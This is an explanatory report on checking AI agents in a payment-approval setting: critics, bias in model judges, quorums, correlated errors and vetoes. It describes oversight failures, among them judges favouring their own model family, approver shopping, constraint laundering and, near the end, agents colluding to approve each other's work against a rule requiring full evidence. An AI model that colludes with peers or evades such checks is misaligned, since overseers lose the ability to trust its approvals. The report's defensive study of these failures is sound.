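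The study tests judgment more than separation, because the critic could replace an answer as well as reject it. An approval agent with that power could rewrite an invoice and then approve its own version. The agents also all saw the original question, an advantage that the payment company's approval agent lacked. All three models are now well behind the best available, and multiple-choice questions are very different from invoices. Still, the experiment does not support an owner's assumption that adding a critic will catch most errors. Barrak did the work with zuvu.ai, an industrial partner that develops AI tools.

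### Whether models favour their own kind

An approval agent that reads another agent's work resembles a model judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. Most research on model judges is about ranking models, but it is relevant here because approval agents may also be lenient towards work that resembles their own.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form, to measure how far each judge and each candidate made the same mistakes. Their measure builds on an older one, error consistency:

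k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91%, k is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model assigns to each option.

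Judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation reflects ability, since good models tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. The researchers also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which matters when several agents vote.

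Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether AI judges favour answers from models in their own family. Judges from four families of open-weight models (those whose developers publish the model files) made 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers, and no judge assessed its own output. A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they really are better, so the researchers took one family's answers at a time and compared how that family's judge assessed them with how the other three judges did.

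Every judge favored its own model family, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. The simpler calculation, which compares how one judge treats different families, had made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral because it didn't separate bias from quality. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for human verdicts, although their two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs. Familiarity may explain much of it. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge per token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusting for this removed 61% of the effect.

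The same judges were also unreliable in a more basic way, picking a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of two answers. A company choosing an approval agent should probably worry about this kind of unreliability before favoritism toward models from the same family.

Results for newer models are mixed. In *GAUGE* (2026), which used a seven-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and its margin over GPT-5.5 was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favoured their own model families when grading how agents handled complaints, though GPT-5 was by far the least biased. Giving judges a written marking scheme doesn't eliminate this bias, according to *Self-Preference Bias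 in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and judges favour their own answers more when they recognise them.

By contrast, *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found no strong pattern of this kind among leading models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than other judges were. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses earlier data on whether models prefer text by other models, and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. But if models prefer machine-written prose regardless of which model wrote it, using a checker from another developer won't remove that preference.

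Favouritism seems common but usually modest, and none of these tests involved stopping a fraudulent payment. The company can't tell from a few points' advantage in a comparison of essays how many bad invoices would get through. It could avoid much of the problem by showing the approval agent the original documents rather than the records agent's summary. The approval agent would then see little model-written text to favour, unless the fraudster had used a model to write the invoice. The company could also plant some bad invoices and count how many get past both agents.

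### Separate powers for agents, software and people

Some proposals go further and divide power among agents, software and people. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) uses the term Logic Monopoly for an arrangement in which each agent plans, carries out and evaluates its own actions. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) extends the term to a whole society of agents that does all three out of human view. By this wider definition, the payment company's agents hold a Logic Monopoly over every invoice under 10,000 euros, however carefully the company separates them from one another.

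In AgentCity, agents propose rules and vote on them. The rules are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that anyone can read and that run as written. Ordinary software then does the work within those rules. Humans judge what went wrong, and they answer for it because every agent has a traceable owner who receives its rewards and penalties. Humans also write a top layer of rules that no agent can change. The agents that write rules see performance data but not the software's internal state. The human adjudicators see the audit trail and the votes but cannot give orders to the rule-writing agents or the software.

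At the payment company, agents might adopt a rule that no invoice is paid without a matching delivery note. Software would apply the rule to each payment, and the finance director would deal with violations. This is attractive because nobody can talk a fixed program into making an exception, and its mistakes are unlike a model's. But the software can only compare the documents it has. If a model enters the wrong quantity from the delivery note, the program will check the invoice against that wrong quantity.

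The company would also want to change how AgentCity divides control between humans and agents. Humans set minimum stakes and the thresholds for freezing an agent, among other things, while agents set budgets, deadlines and quality standards. A finance director would surely want humans to set the 10,000-euro limit. Ruan and Zhang also rely on "clerk" agents supplied with the system, one of which turns the agents' decisions into code. The system restricts and audits the clerks, but Ruan and Zhang leave for future work the analysis of what happens if clerks act against the system.

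So far the case for these designs is mostly argument. Ruan's working paper has not been peer-reviewed, and its main example, a cross-border financial settlement, is a case study of the design on paper. The abstract of *AgentCity* describes a pre-registered experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents drawing on a shared pool of resources, but reports no result. Both papers cite alarming figures, including an 84.30% success rate for attacks on agents in one benchmark, but these figures measure the problem and don't show that separating powers reduces it.

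The central claim of *AgentCity* is that the whole group will behave well if owners answer for their agents and most owners are reasonable. Yet one of the problems listed in Ruan's earlier paper is that individually aligned agents can end up colluding. Accountability might prevent this, but that needs to be tested.

Both authors work at the NetX Foundation, and Ruan's design runs on NetX's blockchain with a token called $NETX, so they have a commercial interest in concluding that agents need such infrastructure. The division of powers doesn't depend on a blockchain. A company that owns all its agents can keep the rules in a database the agents cannot edit and have ordinary software enforce them. A public blockchain makes more sense when the agents belong to different owners who don't trust one another.

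### Whether division only adds handoffs

One objection to dividing roles is that it mostly adds handoffs, each of which costs money and can introduce errors. Barrak's results give this objection some support. The structured chains cost two to three times as much as single models and could take eight to ten times as long, and the later agents sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one. Darapaneni and colleagues' arithmetic, in which risk builds up with every handoff, also supports the objection.

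Cost is the weaker part of her case, at least for payments. The most expensive single model in Barrak's tests cost about 1.3 US cents per question, so tripling that adds less than three cents. If one invoice in 1,000 is a fraud worth 5,000 euros, fraud costs the company an average of 5 euros per invoice, and a checker that stops only a fifth of it saves 1 euro. False alarms would cost more than the computing. If the checker holds up 2% of good invoices and each takes 10 euros' worth of staff time to clear, that adds another 20 cents per invoice, which still leaves the company ahead. For booking meeting rooms, the checker would cost more than it saved.

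Her point about errors is right for a chain in which each agent works from what the last one sent. Suppose the stranger has a one in ten chance of deceiving the records agent. If the approval agent relies on the resulting record, his chance of being paid is still one in ten, so the extra agent adds no protection. If the approval agent also needs a delivery note from the warehouse, and the stranger has an independent one in ten chance of faking it, his chance of being paid falls to one in a hundred. The company would do better to add one check like this where new bank accounts enter the records than to add a critic after every step.

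## When does approval by several agents count for more than approval by one?

The payment company could give several agents the same job, instead of different jobs, and count their votes. For example, it could replace its one approval agent with five and pay an invoice only if at least three approve it. An action's quorum is the number of approvals it needs from a fixed group.

A single agent can't form a quorum, so single-agent systems have no such control to carry over. The nearest equivalent is to ask the agent the same question several times and take the most common answer. The answers can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Wang and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and called it self-consistency. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage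 points. The method can remove mistakes that a model makes on only some attempts, but not those it makes every time, such as always misreading an invoice in the same way.

### Why a majority can beat its members

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than the people in it, a result now called Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an odd number of voters each have the same chance of being right, which is better than half. Their mistakes must also be independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. But if each voter is wrong more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

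If each of five independent voters errs with probability x, the majority errs when three, four or five of them do:

H(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which voters are wrong. With x at 10%, H(x) is 0.86%, so five agents that each get one invoice in ten wrong would together get fewer than one in a hundred wrong.

Patel and colleagues base a product design on this arithmetic. Their system splits a job into small tasks, gives each task to several agents running different models, and takes the most popular answer. They calculate that a vote among five agents, each with a 5% error rate, would be wrong about 0.11% of the time, and that increasing to 13 agents when the vote is close would reduce errors to 3.4 per million. They work at Lyzr, which sells tools for building agents.

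These figures depend on two assumptions about mistakes, one of which is that runs with different random seeds err independently. Patel and colleagues relax this assumption later in their analysis, but the calculation above needs it. If a shared misunderstanding makes most of the agents wrong on one task in 1,000, the majority will be wrong on at least about 1,000 tasks per million, however many agents vote.

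The other assumption is that agents that are wrong will usually give different answers, so no wrong answer wins the vote. That may be reasonable when agents extract a number from a contract. It can't be true of approvals, because there are only two possible votes, so any two agents that are wrong about an invoice vote the same way.

### Quorums for unreliable members

Engineers who run databases on several computers use quorums for a different reason, which is to make the computers reach the same decision even if some fail. Let f be the largest number of computers that may fail at once.

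If failed members merely stop, 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f failures. With f = 1, there are three members and a quorum of two, so when one member stops, the other two can still decide. Any two quorums also share at least one member. If one pair has decided to pay an invoice, the shared member knows this and will refuse to join a later decision to reject it.

Three members are too few if a failed member may do anything, including lie. Suppose A, B and C vote on an invoice, and C is malicious. C tells A that it votes to approve and tells B that it votes to reject. A and C now form a quorum for paying, B and C form one for rejecting, and the only member in both is C, which lied. Engineers call such faults Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan when some are traitors.

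A group needs 3f + 1 members and a quorum of 2f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine members. Any two quorums then share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 members. At most f of those are faulty, so at least one is honest and will not sign contradictory decisions. With f = 1, a group of four needs three approvals, and any two sets of three share at least two members.

A company that owns all its agents may not need this protection. If one trusted program collects the votes and records the result, C can't give different voters conflicting accounts. Overlapping quorums matter when the voters have no single vote counter or don't all trust the one they have.

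Patel and colleagues treat a mistaken agent like a computer that has stopped, so they use 2f + 1 agents rather than 3f + 1 to tolerate f mistaken ones. The comparison is loose, because a stopped computer casts no vote, whereas a mistaken agent votes to pay. But 2f + 1 is enough for a trusted program that waits for every vote, since f + 1 correct votes outnumber f wrong ones. It is hard to know f, however. Engineers can make it unlikely that many computers fail together by putting them in different buildings with separate power supplies, but putting agents on separate computers doesn't limit how many of them one forged invoice can fool.

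### When the voters make the same mistakes

Suppose the company's five approval agents still err 10% of the time each, but some of their mistakes have a common cause. In 5% of cases, a shared problem, such as a forged document that looks convincing to every model, makes each agent err with probability 0.9. To keep the average at 10%, each must err with probability 0.0579 in the other 95% of cases, because 0.95 × 0.0579 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.1.

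Let s be the share of cases with a common cause, p the ordinary error rate and r the error rate during a shared failure. The majority then errs with probability

E = (1 − s) × H(p) + s × H(r)

Here H(p) is 0.18% and H(r) is 99.1%, so E is 0.95 × 0.18% + 0.05 × 99.1%, or about 5.1%. That is six times the figure for independent voters, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures.

| | Independent mistakes | Some shared mistakes |
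|---|---|---|
| One agent is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| The majority of 5 is wrong | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| The majority of 101 is wrong | practically 0% | 5.0% |
| All 5 are wrong | 0.001% | 3.0% |
| A unanimous vote turns out to be wrong | 0.002% | 4.0% |

Testing each agent alone would not reveal the problem, because every agent errs 10% of the time in both columns. Adding agents hardly helps either. A majority vote among 101 agents still fails whenever the shared failure occurs, so its error rate stays at 5%.

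Unanimity is also much weaker evidence when voters share failures. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) uses the same kind of model with nine voters, and calculates results from every possible combination of votes rather than running live agents. Shared failures occur in 10% of cases, and each voter errs 20% of the time in the rest. If each voter errs 90% of the time during a shared failure, the group's decision is wrong 24% of the time when the vote is unanimous, compared with about 12% of the time overall.

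An owner who can get a second opinion on only some decisions needs to know how bad shared failures are before choosing which decisions to check. In Krishnamaneni's model, with checks on about a quarter of cases, checking the closest votes works well if shared failures make each voter wrong 80% of the time. It leaves 7.93% of decisions wrong, against 9.06% for random checks. If shared failures make each voter wrong 90% of the time, checking the closest votes leaves 9.98% wrong, against 9.41% for random checks and 6.73% for the best rule, which starts with the unanimous votes. The checker also has to be immune to the shared failure. If it is always wrong in those cases, checking every decision is slightly worse than checking none.

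These models show what effect shared mistakes would have, but whether agents make them is an empirical question. Software engineers faced the same question in the 1970s and 1980s, when some proposed having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output, a method called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson tested it in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. Over a million tests, the versions were individually very reliable, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people get those same parts wrong.

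Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on the same benchmark, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, according to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*. If models chose at random among the wrong options on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and it held across developers and architectures. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the trend probably doesn't depend on how one study measured it. If the trend has continued, the most capable models, which a company would most want on a committee, are also the most likely to fail together.

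The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so the company can't use it directly to estimate how many bad invoices would be approved. For a vote with two options, the company needs to know how often three or more of its agents approve the same bad invoice. It can learn this only by testing them on the same invoices.

### Voters that follow one another

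Agents can also make the same mistake because one copies another. Suppose the company's five approval agents vote in turn in a shared channel, and the last four follow the first. The majority is then wrong 10% of the time, as often as one agent, although the record shows five approvals.

The psychologist Solomon Asch showed this kind of conformity in people in the 1950s. He asked participants to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. Participants went along about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately. Weng, Chen and Wang ran comparable experiments on language models in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) and found that models sometimes gave up answers they had got right alone after seeing other agents agree on a wrong one. People may conform to avoid embarrassment, but a model has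 a different reason to conform, because it works out its answer from text that includes the other agents' answers, which are often useful evidence. Even a sensible voter will take some account of them, which makes its vote less informative.

Agents left to talk until they agree may also never reach agreement. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of those starting numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent saw the others' proposals and reasons, and the run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop.

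With no malicious agents, only 41.6% of runs ended in a valid agreement. All the agents ran on small open-weight models from one family, and model size made a large difference. Groups using Qwen3-14B succeeded 67.4% of the time, while groups using Qwen3-8B succeeded 15.8% of the time. Success fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of 16. Merely mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present reduced the 14B model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding even one malicious agent to a group of eight honest ones made agreement much rarer.

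Most of the failures were stalls, in which the group ran out of time. Groups seldom settled on an invalid number. For the payment company, a stall means a late payment, which is much better than a fraudulent one. The models are far weaker than the best available, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to what a leading model would do. The task also doesn't require discussion, because a short program could collect the starting numbers and pick the lowest every time. The company should likewise let software count its agents' votes rather than ask the agents to decide when they have agreed.

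### Agreement without validity

Even if the votes are private, the software counts them correctly and no agent is malicious, the company could still pay the stranger's fake supplier, because a count shows only that the agents agreed. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) names this failure. An honest voter, in the paper's sense, follows the voting rules but may be wrong. It signs its own votes, answers on time and never votes two ways on the same question.

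A proof by He and Yu shows that no rule based only on who voted and how can guarantee a valid decision. It compares a case where four agents approve a genuine invoice with one where the same four approve a forged invoice. The signed votes are identical, so the rule must treat both invoices alike. A guarantee requires something more, such as a trusted check of the facts, independent evidence, or a justified limit on how many honest voters will approve the same bad invoice.

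Most of the paper develops the last of these options. It uses five quantities:

- N is the number of voters, and q is the quorum.
- f is the largest number of Byzantine voters.
- e is the largest number of honest voters that may approve the same bad invoice.
- u is the largest number of honest voters that may fail to approve a good invoice, whether they reject it, abstain or time out.

A safe and workable quorum has to meet three conditions:

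1. q > f + e, so that a bad invoice cannot collect enough approvals.
2. 2q − N > f, so that two contradictory decisions cannot both go through.
3. q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good invoice can still collect enough approvals when the Byzantine voters refuse to cooperate.

The second condition is the overlap rule from ordinary Byzantine quorums. It doesn't count mistaken honest voters, because a voter that votes only once can't help pass two contradictory decisions, even if its vote is wrong. If e and u are both zero, the conditions reduce to the classical result, and with 3f + 1 voters the only quorum size that works is 2f + 1.

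In one example, there are four voters, one of whom may be malicious, and every honest voter approves good invoices (N = 4, f = 1, u = 0). If at most one honest voter could mistakenly approve a forged invoice, the first condition requires q > 2, the second requires q > 2.5, and the third requires q ≤ 3, so a quorum of three works. If two honest voters could mistakenly approve it, the first condition requires all four approvals. A malicious voter could then block every payment by withholding its approval, so no quorum satisfies all three conditions. The table adds larger groups, all with f = 1.

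| Voters (N) | Honest voters fooled (e) | Honest voters unavailable (u) | Smallest safe quorum | Largest reachable quorum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Quorum of 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | None works |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Quorum of 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 | None works |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Quorum of 4 |

A fifth voter solves the problem only if the forgery doesn't fool it too. If the company adds another copy of a model the forgery already fooled, N and e both rise by one and the group is no better off.

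The conditions are easy to apply once e is known, but e depends on the acceptable risk. He and Yu define it as the smallest number for which the chance of more than e honest voters being fooled stays within that risk. If none of the company's five agents is malicious, their mistakes are independent, and the company accepts a 1% risk, the earlier error rates for bad invoices give an e of 2, so three approvals are enough. With the shared failure, all five agents are wrong about 3% of the time, so at a 1% risk e is 5 and even unanimous approval is not safe.

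A more cautious owner could count every fooled voter as Byzantine. The classical rule then requires 3(f + e) + 1 voters, so f = 1 and e = 1 would require seven instead of four. He and Yu call this deliberately pessimistic, since a fooled voter doesn't tell different members different things. The owner would also still have to estimate e.

### Making the votes more independent

Conformity is the easiest cause of shared mistakes to remove. The software can collect every agent's vote before it shows any agent the others' votes. If the company has the agents discuss an invoice afterwards, it can keep the blind first votes and send the invoice to a person when the discussion turns a rejection into an approval. Blind voting doesn't help when the agents share training or evidence, because they can make the same mistake without communicating.

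Using different models should help with the problem of shared training. He and Yu (2026) test this in a companion paper, *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, about agents that manage cloud computing systems. An agent might respond to a failed database connection by opening the database to the whole internet. Ordinary access checks would let this through, because the agent has permission to change the firewall and the change is technically correct. In the proposed design, two to seven validator agents vote on each change before it is made, with more votes for riskier changes. Each validator works in an isolated environment and can't carry out the change itself. The software picks validators with different models and roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and gives some of them a veto.

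In a prototype test of 120 unsafe changes, with five runs each, the mixed quorum approved 0.3%, or about two runs in 600. A quorum of the same size made of copies of one model approved 21.0%, no better than the 18.5% approved by a single agent. The mixed quorum also rejected 3.1% of safe changes, fewer than either alternative. Its median decision time ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk.

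Differences in independence may not explain all of this large gap. The copies all ran on a compact, fast model, while the mixed quorum could use two leading models from different developers. The single agent reviewed its own proposal, and Khullar and colleagues found that models are more lenient when they do this. When the validators had generic instructions instead of specialised ones, the system approved 14.8% of unsafe changes, so part of the benefit seems to come from telling validators to look for different things. He and Yu also built the scenarios from templates, and the prototype belongs to their own OpenKedge framework.

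They then simulated stronger correlation between the validators' failures. The mixed quorum approved 0.1% of unsafe changes with no correlation and 8.4% with complete correlation. A company can't tell from its models' names where it falls in this range.

An organization that uses several agents to approve invoices can at least avoid counting copies of the same model as separate voters. If three of its five agents run on one model, a flaw in that model can lead all three to approve a bad invoice, and they form a majority whatever the other two decide. Requiring four approvals means that at least one agent running on another model must agree. However, a model chosen for variety may be less accurate and reject more good invoices.

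### Quorums without a trusted counter

Some developers want agents with different owners to make joint decisions on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. These developers need Byzantine quorums more than the payment company does, because no one program counts the votes for everyone. Mistakes are also more serious there because, as Algithami (2026) points out in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, finalised transactions are irreversible.

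*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes two existing designs. In BlockAgents, a leader makes a proposal, the agents debate it, and a majority must accept it. In Trusted MultiLLMN, the leader changes each round, agents with better reputations have more votes, and a proposal needs more than two-thirds of the votes. Both designs have to start again when a malicious leader's proposal fails. Both can also accept a mediocre proposal without considering a better one, because the agents vote only on the leader's proposal.

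Jo's alternative has no leader. Worker agents write answers without communicating, and evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system combines the scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' scores. For a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three evaluators give 17, 18 and 18 and two malicious ones give 0, the median is 17, while the average would be 10.6. Extreme scores have little influence as long as most evaluators are honest.

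Using the median score protects against a minority of dishonest evaluators, but not against a majority that make the same mistake. If three honest evaluators all give a forged document 18, the median is 18, and the one evaluator that noticed the forgery looks like an outlier. Jo assumes that honest agents don't produce answers far outside a known range of quality, but shared mistakes can violate this kind of assumption.

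Cryptography can make a quorum hard to bypass. In the threshold signing schemes that Algithami describes as protection for valuable keys, several parties each hold part of a signing key, and enough of them must cooperate to sign a transaction. A thief who steals one part cannot move the money. But if the agents holding the parts all believe the stranger's invoice is genuine, they will still produce a valid signature.

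### Measuring independence

He and Yu advise treating diversity as a hypothesis and testing it. The payment company could plant fake invoices among the real ones and record how many of its five agents approve each fake. The important figure is how often at least three approve the same one. The company has to measure this directly, because two committees can have the same individual error rates and the same correlation between pairs but differ greatly in how often most of their members fail together.

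Showing that failures are rare takes a large test. If none of 300 planted fakes gets majority approval, the company can be 95% confident only that the true approval rate for such fakes is below about 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, the company would need about three million fakes. The fakes also have to resemble what a fraudster would send, but a fraudster can choose a kind of invoice the company never tested, or buy access to the same models and keep changing his invoice until they all approve it.

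The results also go out of date. He and Yu suggest repeating the tests about every 30 days, and immediately when a model, a tool or a source of evidence changes. A developer may update a model without notice, so the company could be relying on measurements of a model it no longer uses. These are good reasons to treat a measured e as a rough estimate and to leave some margin in the quorum.

Five different models would still have relied on the stranger's false supplier record. He and Yu acknowledge that shared evidence can matter more than differences between models. Gradient Institute recommends using different methods, such as human review and rule-based checks, and treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign.

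### Three consistent agents and an inconsistent group

Voting can go wrong even when the agents make no shared mistakes and each reasons correctly from its own beliefs. Suppose the company pays an invoice only if the goods arrived and the price matches the contract. Three agents vote on each condition and on whether to pay.

| | Did the goods arrive? | Does the price match? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
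| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every agent applies the rule correctly, yet a majority accepts each condition for payment and a majority refuses to pay. Lawyers noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and Kornhauser and Sager named it the doctrinal paradox. Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that it extends beyond majority voting. If a method treats all voters alike and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question, it cannot always turn consistent individual judgments on connected questions into consistent group judgments.

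The company therefore has to give up one of the votes. It can let the agents vote on the two conditions and have software work out whether to pay, or it can count only the votes on payment. If each agent independently errs 10% of the time on each condition, the company wrongly refuses 5.5% of good invoices when agents vote on the conditions and 9.5% when they vote on payment. If the goods never arrived but the price is right, it pays 2.7% of the time when they vote on the conditions and 2.3% when they vote on payment. Voting on payment is therefore slightly safer against fraud but delays many more honest suppliers.

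When agents vote on the conditions for payment, the record also shows why the company paid. Voting this way suits agents that see different evidence, since one can judge the delivery note and another the contract without either having to judge the whole payment.

The company should commit to one method, whichever it prefers, before any votes come in. Otherwise an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and combines their results, could get the invoice in the table paid by asking about the conditions, or refused by asking about payment. A check on the votes would not detect this, because the orchestrator would not have changed any of them.

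## Can one party still refuse or stop an action when many agents are at work?

A veto lets one party block an action whatever the others decide, whereas a majority vote can approve it over someone's objection. When the payment company had one agent, the employee who reviewed invoices over 10,000 euros could veto them. Her refusal was final because a large invoice had no other route to the bank. The company could also stop all payments by switching off one program. With several agents, a refused request may reach the bank by another route, and switching off one agent may leave the rest running.

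### All must agree, or any may approve

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes software that enforces an owner's rules while agents run, and describes two ways to combine permissions from several parties. Under "all-of" authority, every party concerned must agree, so each has a veto. A purchase, for example, might need approval from the requester, the manager and the finance department. Under "any-of" authority, one qualified party is enough, as when any senior clinician may authorise an exception in an emergency.

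All-of authority covers only the actions that every party permits, while any-of authority covers any action that at least one party permits. Under all-of authority, if the manager has authorised only hardware and the finance department only software, the agents can buy nothing, and SARC aborts the task. Besanson makes all-of the default. A designer who wants any-of has to declare it and say who qualifies, because otherwise agents could act without permissions that the action needed.

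The choice matters a lot when approvers make mistakes. Suppose five approval agents each wrongly block 5% of good invoices and wrongly accept 20% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If approval from any one agent is enough, the company pays nearly every good invoice, but also 67% (1 − 0.8^5) of the bad ones. If all five must approve, it pays only 0.03% (0.2^5) of the bad invoices, but only 77% (0.95^5) of the good ones.

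| Agents with a veto | Good invoices paid | Bad invoices paid (independent mistakes) | Bad invoices paid (some shared mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 90% | 4% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 77% | 0.03% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 60% | practically 0% | 1.7% |

In the last column, 5% of the bad invoices are such good forgeries that each agent misses them 90% of the time. Each agent still misses 20% of bad invoices on average, but five vetoes let through almost 100 times as many as they would if the agents' mistakes were independent. Agents with similar judgment would also block many of the same good invoices, so each extra veto would block fewer additional good invoices as well as catch fewer additional bad ones. Five identical agents would pay 95% of good invoices and 20% of bad ones, the same as one agent.

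Even if the agents make mistakes independently, the company shouldn't give many of them a veto. Suppose again that one invoice in 1,000 is a fraud worth 5,000 euros and that each wrongly blocked invoice takes 10 euros of staff time to clear. Per 1,000 invoices, adding a second agent with a veto costs about 475 euros in extra false alarms and prevents 800 euros of fraud on average. Adding a third costs about another 450 euros but prevents only another 160 euros of fraud.

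### How a refusal fails

The company may have any-of authority without having chosen it. Suppose it runs three instances of the approval agent to clear a backlog, and when one refuses an invoice, software sends it to the next free instance. A bad invoice that each instance would accept 20% of the time now has a 49% chance of approval. A program that automatically retries failed requests can cause this kind of approver shopping without any agent scheming.

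Keeping each refusal attached to its invoice works here too, if all the approvers share the record of refusals. The software also has to recognise a refused invoice that comes back with a new number or split in two.

A related failure, which Besanson calls constraint laundering, occurs when an agent with a rule against some action passes the work to an agent without that rule. He proposes that every agent inherit the rules of the agent that called it. Sometimes the second agent lacks the information to apply an inherited rule, as when first-time suppliers need review but the payment agent sees only an account number and an amount. SARC then applies the rule at the point closest to the action where the information is available, which might be the orchestrator.

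A veto over one step can also fail because its holder has no reason to use it. In the stranger's fraud, each step was acceptable on its own. Besanson discusses a proposal by Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy for policies that apply to whole sequences of steps. Such a policy estimates the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation. The payment company could put a veto based on such a policy just before the money leaves. The veto's holder would need very broad access to information, because it would have to see everything the other agents had done.

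The opposite problem is deadlock, in which parties block one another by refusing to act. Suppose the payment agent refuses to pay until the warehouse confirms delivery, and a supplier's agent refuses to ship until it sees proof of payment. Both rules are sensible, but the agents could wait forever. Besanson does not want agents to resolve the deadlock by negotiating in ordinary language, because nobody could properly audit the result. The designer should decide in advance which rule takes precedence (he puts regulation above contracts and contracts above internal rules), or a person should decide the case.

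Sending cases to people takes a lot of staff time even without deadlocks. Besanson simulated batches of 1,000 purchase orders, with extra checks for new suppliers and for orders above 50,000 euros. About 160 orders per batch went to a person, or 16 hours of work if each takes six minutes, as he assumed. SARC let through no orders above the limit without approval, compared with about 27 when the company only audited orders afterwards. He first assumed that the checks were perfect. When he made 10% of them miss a violation and let enforcement fail 5% of the time, 3.66 unapproved orders got through.

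### What unanimity does to institutions

The political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone whose agreement is necessary for a change a veto player. In his theory, change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move further apart. Adding a veto player whose preferences fall within the range of the existing ones makes no difference, much as adding another copy of the same approval agent does almost nothing.

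Poland–Lithuania had an unusually strict unanimity rule, the liberum veto, which let one deputy end a session of parliament and void everything it had passed. A deputy first used it to break up a session in 1652. Foreign powers bribed deputies to use it, and during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one parliament passed any laws. Nobles sometimes got around the veto by forming confederations, which could decide by majority. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what remained of the country, and the veto was only one of several causes.

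An attacker who takes over one agent with a veto can block every payment. Vetoes also protect only against harmful actions, not against harm from failing to act. They suit payments, because the money stays in the account when the parties disagree. A veto would be a terrible rule for cancelling a stolen key, because the thief could keep using the key while the cancellation was blocked.

Agents may also work around a rule that blocks everything. *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes an experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which pairs of agents did a series of ten tasks and judged each other's work. The instructions required each agent to reject its partner's work unless it had seen the complete log. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters and an agent could send only 1,000 per turn, so no agent could meet this condition. The pair shared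 a bonus for each verdict that matched the truth. Across ten leading models, the agents came to approve each other's work anyway in 94% of the series.

The agents had solved 85 to 94% of the tasks correctly, so most of these approvals were accurate, and rejecting everything would have been useless to an employer. But an owner who relies on an agent's veto needs the agent to refuse when the required evidence is missing, even if the work is probably fine, because a forged invoice can also look fine.

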